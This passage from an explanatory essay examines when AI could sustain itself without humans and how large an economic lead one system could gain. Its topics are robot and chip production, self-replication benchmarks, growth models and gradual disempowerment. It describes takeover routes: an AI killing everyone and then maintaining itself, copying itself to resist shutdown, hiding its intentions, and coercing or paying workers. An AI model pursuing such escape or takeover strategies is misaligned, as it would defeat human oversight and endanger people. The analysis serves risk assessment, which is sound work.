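6. **Construction.** Somebody has to build the data centres, the factories and the robots themselves.

To keep going for centuries, they would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, cope with their own heat and pollution, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. Cotra's milestone is stricter here than the displacement scenario requires, because a system could wipe people out and then break down a hundred years later without ever having been self-sufficient in her sense.

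Ability alone would not meet the definition. If everyone died while people still maintained the power stations, an AI that knew how to do the job might not have enough robots in the right places to take over. Cotra does not expect a long gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work once they can, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold them back by more than a couple of years.

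In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes two milestones. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly, and parity when losing the machines would slow it down more than losing the people. In farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machinery, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, because tractors can't harvest a whole country's wheat on their own. She says the same is true of every major sector today. An industry can therefore look almost fully automated and still stop when the people leave.

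She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have passed it, while AI production, meaning everything from mines to chip factories, will reach it later. Nobody will see the moment when either becomes adequate, because no company would hand its work over to machines that could only just manage it.

### Closure and the last one per cent

Engineers who design self-copying machines use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that such a system can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A computer virus has full information closure because it carries all the instructions it needs to copy itself, but it does not make the computers it runs on.

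According to a 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon, closure requires that the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that meets the first requirement can still fail the third. If 10 per cent of its machines wear out each year and it can rebuild only 8 per cent, it will eventually shrink to nothing.

Freitas and Merkle see no fundamental obstacle to 100 per cent closure. They quote the argument that American factories, taken together, must be able to make more factories, because that is where the existing ones came from. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close by itself a century ago, taking in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turning out finished cars. But people worked in all of these factories, so the examples don't show that machinery can reproduce unattended.

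Several studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because people likewise make most of their own bodies' chemicals but must get vitamin C from food. If a system with closure C receives a mass m of vitamin parts, the total mass M that it can build satisfies

M = m + C × M, so M = m/(1 − C).

As Freitas and Merkle note, 90 per cent closure turns each tonne of supplies into 10 tonnes of machinery. At 99 per cent, each tonne becomes 100. This works very well for a Moon base with regular deliveries from Earth. Without deliveries, a system at 99 per cent closure that starts with 1,000 tonnes of the parts it cannot make could build 100,000 tonnes of machinery, and then production would stop. Those parts cannot simply be left out, because a robot that lacks one part in a hundred may not work at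 all.

Microchips are usually the first vitamin part listed. Freitas and Merkle describe a machine weighing several tonnes that makes chips weighing a hundred grams or so, and the machine itself contains chips. Chips are the hardest part to make, and an AI needs them to think. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that full closure must include the tools that make the parts as well as the parts themselves. A chip factory needs lithography machines, which need lenses, lasers and motors, and making each of these requires further tools.

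The last one per cent might be easier than this suggests, because an AI would not have to keep today's designs. It could make older, simpler chips in a simpler factory and accept slower thinking, or redesign its robots to use fewer kinds of parts. Chips are also small and light, so a large supply takes up little space. But every redesign needs testing, and an AI that had already killed everyone would have to get the new designs working before its stocks ran out.

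### Two forecasts

Estimates of when AI could do all this differ greatly. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine in 2026. Lee is a journalist who has long written about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | Likelier still | Less than 10% |
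| Median forecast | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10–20% |

**Hands.** Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, as was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip something firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply that a robot could use other sensors instead, as some self-driving cars use lasers to make up for what cameras miss.

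Lee himself weakens this objection by saying that very cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

He attaches more weight to repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. His concern is partly about profit, which an AI with no competitors would not need, but breakdowns would still use up labour. Suppose that mending a robot takes another robot ten hours. Repairs then take a fifth of all the robots' labour if each robot breaks down after 50 hours of work, and all of it if each breaks down after ten.

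To estimate how quickly robots could scale up, Cotra would extrapolate from the growth in robot production once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and the hundred million or billion robots that would replace people. He points to Starship, whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks that machines will take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and leave people the rest. The remaining work is hard to automate because it requires being in scattered places, such as a particular mine in Chile, up a telephone pole, or in the crawl space under a building. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to pick up many of these jobs at about the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation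 and essay writing together.

**Tacit knowledge** is what skilled workers know but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a certain fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that either companies will have trained AI on this knowledge, because doing so is profitable, or AI will be good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

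Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants, and that people are there mainly to fix what goes wrong. But Cotra's case does not depend on saving wages. AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and new plants are hard to open elsewhere partly because skilled staff are scarce. If companies bring AI into the plants to make up for that shortage, it will learn the unwritten knowledge on the job, and Lee's thought experiment will no longer apply.

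Lee has the better evidence about robots so far, since many have arrived later than their makers promised. But his examples come from ordinary companies and engineers, while Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and speed up engineering. The more doubtful that assumption is, the stronger Lee's position. The most useful evidence for settling the matter would be a detailed list of the jobs that keep AI running. Neither of them has one, though Cotra would like somebody to make it.

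*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) proposes a list of 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, and concludes that full independence could take more than a century. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, so they are closer to a survey of common opinion than to an engineering estimate.

### Fewer and fewer workers

Both debaters expect a weaker milestone to come first. An AI might run an economy by using its expertise to direct people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical work. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

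Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep AIs running. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but thinks it plausible that thousands could eventually be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee says far more than thousands would be needed because there are so many scattered jobs to do, and at one point suggests tens of millions.

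The fewer human workers an AI needs, the easier a takeover becomes. An AI that needs 20 million willing workers must govern something like a country, and those workers can strike, while one that needs 2,000 might manage with a small group it had bribed, threatened or won over. The danger therefore grows well before the last human job disappears, and Cotra suggests tracking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

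### Robots, chip plants and self-copying software in late 2026

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They warn against trusting this trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing and most of the robots could do little useful work.

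Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone shipped more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total. The body did not disclose how it counted. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a much lower figure. Estimates from two market research firms, both reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, are also much lower. The one in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* credits the manufacturer AgiBot with about 8,400 robots and 44 per cent of the market, which implies a world total of about 19,000. The one in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives AgiBot 9,700 robots and 43.1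 per cent, which implies about 22,500. Even the lowest of these totals is more than manufacturers made in the whole of 2025.

The number of robots produced is weak evidence of how useful they are. Liao reports that UBTECH's robots have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and several other exhibitors at a Beijing conference also described their factory work as trials. PrimeBOT's 10,000 robots are for homes, shops and schools. Li (2026) says in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production is ahead of proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

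Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in California in October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. He warned investors that output would grow slowly at first, and reliability remains a major problem. Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought all the reducers now made worldwide, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, half of Musk's target for Tesla alone.

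But suppliers can expand, and a new robot factory in China can take as little as six to nine months to build. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave out the possibility of robots building more robots, which could make growth much faster.

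The forecasts depend heavily on how fast robot production grows. China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If world output were 100,000 that year and doubled every year, manufacturers would have made about 51 million in total by the end of 2034, within Cotra's ten years. If output doubled every two years, the total would not pass 50 million until 2041. Fifty million robots might be enough to replace the workers who now keep AI running if the robots were as capable as people and did not break down, but current robots are far less capable than people.

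Far less information is public about **chip plants**. Lee's belief that machines already do most of the routine work is a guess, and Cotra suggests studying how physically automated TSMC is as a possible research project. Measuring the share of tasks that machines perform would not be enough to show whether a plant could run without people, because a plant that was 99 per cent automated could still stop within days if the remaining one per cent was fixing breakdowns.

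**Copying software** is the best-measured area. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, for the skills an AI would need to spread itself across the internet, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

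The models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. A real attempt would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing. If it had four stages and a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings, with simulated services wherever possible, and judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It had seen no model try to copy itself without instructions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are probably better.

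A model that could copy itself perfectly would still depend on people. When it moves to a rented server, people generate the electricity and replace the failed parts. The copy runs on existing chips and doesn't produce new ones. If the model filled every data centre on Earth with copies of itself and everyone then died, all the copies would lose power. Copying could still help an AI trying to escape human control, because a model that exists in many places is hard to switch off. It could then look for ways to end its dependence on people.

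### Ways around the dependence

AI Impacts is probably right that an AI could not secretly build its own chip industry, but it might not need to. If companies automate mines, power stations and factories to save money, an AI can practise every skill it needs as paid work. Nobody would see this as a warning, because it would look like ordinary business. The AI would only have to hide its intentions, which AI Impacts considers much easier. This is the most serious weakness in the argument that people would notice in time.

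Cotra notes that an AI could force some people to build the infrastructure it needs. But forced workers are unreliable. A skilled engineer can damage a chip plant in ways that are hard to detect, and an AI without her unwritten knowledge might be unable to tell sabotage from accidental faults.

An AI with money may also not need coercion, since it could pay people to work. Workers do not have to share their employer's aims or even know who the employer is. An AI that ran a profitable company could commission factories, buy robots and hire people to install them. It would not have to persuade everyone at once, because most people involved would be doing their normal jobs. But paying 20 million workers $20,000 each would cost $400 billion a year, which the AI would have to earn by selling things people wanted. During this period the AI would still need people, and they could stop working if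 they learned what they were building.

**Biological or microscopic machinery** might remove the need for robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing laboratory work by people and robots until it has small, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Bacteria already do this, so physics allows complete closure on a tiny scale. But bacteria don't make computer chips or run an AI, and nobody has built a machine that does both and also copies itself. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might take decades. Cotra is reluctant to call this route very unlikely, because she expects systems far more intelligent than people to discover new technology faster than Lee expects. Evidence about robot hands and gearboxes does little to settle that disagreement.

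Yamakawa notes that people could delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power. They might, for example, insist that human staff run certain power stations and chip plants. This would cost money and slow production, and each company or country would be tempted to let others bear the cost. It could also worsen relations between people and AI, since an AI that wanted to survive would have reason to resent the arrangement or work around it.

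## Growth models: how large a lead one system could gain

A country that required human staff in its power stations and chip plants would fall behind one that automated everything. The size of the gap would depend on how fast an economy could grow without human workers. No such economy has existed, so the estimates come from models and range from a few per cent a year to a doubling every few weeks.

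### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using American industry's 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AGI exists and can control machinery as well as people do, but he assumes no other new technology and no superintelligence.

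Today a new factory is of little use without workers. He argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, their owners could reinvest almost everything, and growth would depend on how fast the whole stock of machines could copy itself.

Binder measures this with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such a set of industries can sustain if they reinvest everything.

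An economy with two industries shows the method. One machine in a metal plant makes 4 tonnes of metal a year. One machine in a machine shop makes 1 new machine a year and uses 1 tonne of metal to do it. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. An owner with 100 machines could divide them in several ways:

| Machines making metal | Machines making machines | Metal (tonnes) | New machines | Growth after wear |
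|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 40% |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70% |
| 10 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30% |

The middle row is the best possible because it wastes no metal and leaves no machine idle. If new machines help build others as soon as they are ready, the stock doubles in about a year.

The need for robots slows growth only modestly. If every machine needs a robot to run it, and a robot takes a tenth as much metal and work as a machine, the 80 machines in the shops can make about 73 machines complete with robots, and growth falls from 70 to 63 per cent. Binder finds much the same in the real data, where even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips has little effect.

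For hundreds of industries the balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

- x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as metal.
- Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment.
- Kx is the whole stock of equipment, so gKx is what they add to it each year.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

In the example, 80 new machines replace 10 and add 70 to a stock of 100, so g is 0.7.

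*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical account of the model, adds costs and delays one at a time. With more expensive mining, an average six-month wait for buildings, and plants running as hard as they would in a national emergency, output doubles in 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years at one plausible savings rate.

All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the current American economy, which has many offices and few makers of machine tools. Energy output then takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets firms adapt their methods to cheap robot labour, and finds a doubling time of four to eight months once growth is under way. Part of the gain comes from using less durable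 equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would contribute a negligible share of output for almost all of its working life.

The calculation's weakest point is that it averages over everything an industry makes. The tables record the dollar value of the electronics a factory buys, but one missing lithography machine could stop production, however small its share of the total. A commenter on *Part 1* suspects that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. The reply is that chips are only a small part of the equipment needed, though a larger category could hide a shortage. Engineers who design self-copying factories have the same problem with "vitamin parts", which the factory can't make for itself and has to import.

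Binder is also not worried that work machines cannot do will limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. But if every product needs the task, production could not grow more than twentyfold. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects someone to have automated the task by then.

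Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a reason to doubt Binder's result, which depends heavily on his assumption that AI can do everything a factory needs. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They estimate that people have historically automated about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, the ceiling on total output would take about 35 years to double. The estimate is rough (they call the measurement "heroic" and used ChatGPT to make it), and it describes a world without AGI.

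### Faster stages and the limit from energy

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up in three stages. They present the piece as a rough note. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

1. AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff who switch to manual work might together raise physical output about tenfold, once.
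2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. The first doublings take about a year.
3. Tiny machines take over the building work, because small things are quicker to make. Doubling might take days or weeks.

Growth speeds up within the second stage because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three last three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some limit has to stop the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar base their limit on how fast animals multiply. Well-fed fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about factories,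 because factories need materials that have to be mined, such as copper.

Energy sets a firmer limit on growth. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the panels' output goes into making more panels, the stock takes at least about seven days to double, which is 0.69 of the payback time.

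According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the power supply of an economy that ran on today's solar panels would have a payback time of about 1.6 years. That economy could not double in less than about 13 months.

The same study sketches a much lighter system, with thin solar panels that need to last only a year. Today's panels are heavier because they contain a lot of material just to survive decades of weather. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of cable, the lighter system's payback time is about ten days. When factories and delays in moving materials are also included, the supply could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell not yet in large-scale use. It would also exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine after a few doublings of world power, although substitutes may exist. The study leaves open whether the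 production of robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could keep up.

Industrial data therefore give some support for doubling in about a year, but only if we assume full automation. Doubling in weeks is consistent with the one physical limit it was checked against, but this falls far short of showing that anyone could do it.

### When a lead widens

If two economies grow along the same exponential path and one starts earlier, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. If both double every year, a leader with a two-year head start stays four times as large as its follower. The table shows how the ratio depends on the growth rate.

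| Head start | Doubling in 30 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 | 1.26 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 4 | 17 million |

A head start that means almost nothing today could therefore be decisive in a faster world, even though it never widens.

A lead widens if one side keeps growing faster. If two economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests only half, the first is about twice as large after two years and 55 times as large after ten. Any country that spent its new wealth on its citizens would therefore fall behind competitors that reinvested theirs.

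Size itself might also speed up growth, if a larger economy can make more robots and more AI researchers and so improve its technology faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, uses an equation in which growth is proportional to the square of size:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace. With k at 0.1, a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.8 develop like this:

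| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The leader's output would become infinite in year 10, so the equation must fail before then. If both economies hit a physical ceiling at 100, the follower reaches it two and a half years after the leader, and they are equal again. The leader would have to make its advantage permanent during those years, for example by disarming the follower or claiming resources that neither side yet owns.

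In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead in AGI would shrink or grow. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, adoption and hardware. Copying shrinks each gap, but the gaps also widen one another. Better AI attracts more users, and more use produces experience that improves the AI.

A simplified version of the model has two gaps of equal size, each of which on its own would shrink by 20 per cent a year. If each gap also adds 10 per cent of its size to the other every year, both still shrink, but by only 10 per cent a year. If each adds 30 per cent, both grow by 10 per cent a year, and a small lead becomes a large one. Self-improving AI could therefore produce a runaway lead, but Sytsma finds that ordinary feedback from customers and profits could too.

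Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, which fell into two broad groups, one where the lead faded and one where it compounded. The share of simulations in each group is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is, because he had no data for several of the most important numbers and tried wide ranges instead. He also assumed that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

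An economy that outgrew all others might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. The first difficulty Davidson sees is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if larger economies grow faster, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country seeking this advantage therefore needs more than half of world output. He thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce over half.

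No country could make advanced chips alone, so leaving the world market would reduce a country's output. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its output was doubling every few months, it would soon recover. The country might also be able to get better terms just by threatening to leave.

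Davidson has most trouble answering the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by directing workers in foreign factories, for example in Germany, and the robots built there would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only by making a large and unprofitable effort to keep its technology at home.

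A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be easier to keep than this suggests, because once AIs do all the research, no human employee would know anything worth stealing. That would stop leaks of designs, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu (2024), in *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy*, reach a starker result in a two-country model. Whenever one country can grow forever by automating every task, the other cannot. This supports the idea that automation widens gaps, but a model with only two countries leaves out the coalitions that Davidson's argument depends on.

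A smaller lead might be enough for military purposes. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, since output has doubled about every 30 years. That holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. American output is about eight times British output, or three doublings, but American technology is nowhere near 90 years ahead.

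Davidson also considers a single company, which is closer to one AI system taking over. The company would have to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected the first doublings after AGI to take about a year. He now finds it more plausible because AI software might improve a great deal before the nine months began.

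### One winner or many?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, through the kind of intelligence explosion that Good had described. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it produces slightly more. He thought a small team with the right insight might be the first to cross a similar threshold in AI.

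Hanson agreed that growth could become enormously faster, but he expected the world to speed up together. Farming and industry had spread widely without giving their inventors control of the world. He thought an intelligent system needs a huge stock of knowledge, most of it in more small pieces than any single team could discover alone. Teams that traded and copied from one another would stay ahead of a team that worked in secret. The disagreement is about how much of an AI's ability comes from a few general insights and how much from things that other people have to supply.

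Evidence from language models has so far supported Hanson's view that AI needs a huge stock of human knowledge. Yudkowsky's side can point out that a few general training methods turned that knowledge into skill at almost everything, and that a model which already has the knowledge may no longer need those who supplied it.

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He calls this slow takeoff, though growth would be far faster than any in history. Binder's transition roughly fits this pattern, with energy output first doubling in four years and then doubling faster. Gradual change makes a surprise victory by a small team less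 likely, because rivals would see what was coming and invest too, but it does much less to stop a rich leader from compounding its advantage.

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement would continue for long enough. He notes that this is a strong claim, since growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Research usually becomes less productive over time, because people find the easy ideas first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

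Whether such a fall prevents an explosion depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability doubles the research it can do in a year, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take another three years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, each one takes longer and progress slows down.

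Thorstad's figure for chips is on the accelerating side of this line. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over those years, so an eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. But better chips were not the only input to designing their successors. An AI that was twice as able might do much less than twice as much useful research if it had to share the same computers and wait for the same experiments. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth would continue, but his evidence does not rule it out.

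AI seems to have plenty of room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion, though this figure doesn't indicate how long such an increase would take.

### The race in late 2026

So far no developer has gained a large lead. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones by about four months. Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gaps could be wider.

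Four months is a short time for a government to react. In an economy that doubled every year, a four-month lead would put the leader only about 25% ahead. That lead would become dangerous if growth sped up before followers could close the gap.

Self-improvement would be the most likely cause, and laboratories report that AI is doing more of their research. Binder writes that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, though his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and it has still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

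These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to take over half of the work to double the speed. The lack of a twofold acceleration therefore shows that a runaway had not begun, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the share reaches 90 per cent.

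### When rivals could stop a leader

A coalition against the leader has to act while it is still large enough to matter. Suppose the leader has a quarter of the world's industrial capacity and doubles it every year, while its rivals have the rest and double theirs every two years. The leader matches their combined capacity after a little over three years. If the doubling times were one month and two months, this would take a little over three months, and many governments take longer than that to pass a budget.

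Early on, rivals can best slow the leader by refusing to sell it the foreign lithography machines, minerals or labor it depends on. They lose this option as the leader approaches what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Similarly, in Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and can do little about a lead once it rests on self-improving AI. A lead that rests on investment and customers is easier to delay or prevent.

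Each member of a coalition would be tempted to defect, because the leader could offer cheap goods and advanced AI to any member that did. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots altogether, the factories would move to a neighboring state. To work, a ban has to hold everywhere for years, even though every participant grows richer by leaving it.

Davidson argues that if 51 of 100 equal powers can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Powers that foresee this might refuse to join the first coalition, which would help the 49. A common ideology or a binding agreement could reassure them, and the problem doesn't arise if the leader is a single country whose government can hold it together.

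All of this concerns economic weight, and Davidson deliberately leaves out war. A country with a tenth of the leader's output could still destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons. The new factories of an economy that doubles every year would also be hard to hide. A coalition could therefore threaten a leader it could no longer outproduce, until the leader found a way to defend itself or disable the weapons. Rivals would have a better chance against a leader that grew in plain view over several years than against one that went from a small lead to self-sufficiency within months.

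### Losing ground without a winner

Competition could still harm people even if no single system pulled far ahead. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI took over these roles one by one, each institution would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI did exactly what its operator wanted.

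The losses would also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer needed taxpayers could ignore voters who objected. Competitors would overtake any firm or country that held back.

Binder expects something similar. He writes that rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and that full automation could put the rulers of every state in the same position.

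One objection is that growth needs human customers. A reader of *Part 1* asks who would buy a car every other day. Another reader replies by comparing the economy to automated factories on an alien planet, which could keep doubling whether or not the native animals wanted their products. Companies and armies could buy from one another, and an arms race has no natural end.

People could become much richer while this happened. Suppose they now consume 80 per cent of output, their consumption grows by 20 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every year. After ten years they would consume about six times as much as they do now, but that would be less than half of one per cent of output. They would be safe as long as their property and votes still counted. If those protections failed, they would be bidding for land and energy against buyers with about 200 times their spending power.

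The weak point in this argument is the inference that people will become powerless once they are unnecessary. People own nearly everything today, and they could tax automated industry and share the proceeds while they still have the votes to do so. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money, but the country still needed them to run its courts, army and oil rigs.

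## Physical calculations: how fast the living world could be converted or made uninhabitable

Even in an economy that no longer needed people, physical limits on energy, materials and heat would restrict how fast any system, however intelligent, could consume living things or make their surroundings uninhabitable.

### Drexler's warning

Freitas and Merkle trace the fear that machines might displace all biological life to the 1910s. The best-known version comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who introduced the term nanotechnology for tiny machines that would build products atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he warned that a single speck of self-copying machinery could destroy all life. He also thought dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He imagined artificial bacteria that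 would spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as the grey goo problem.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that desktop factories with nanoscale parts would be simpler and more efficient than machines that copy themselves. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for their paper, describes runaway replicators as possible in theory but beyond the tools of the time. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", because nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering it would take. He thought the chief danger was what people might deliberately do with powerful technology.

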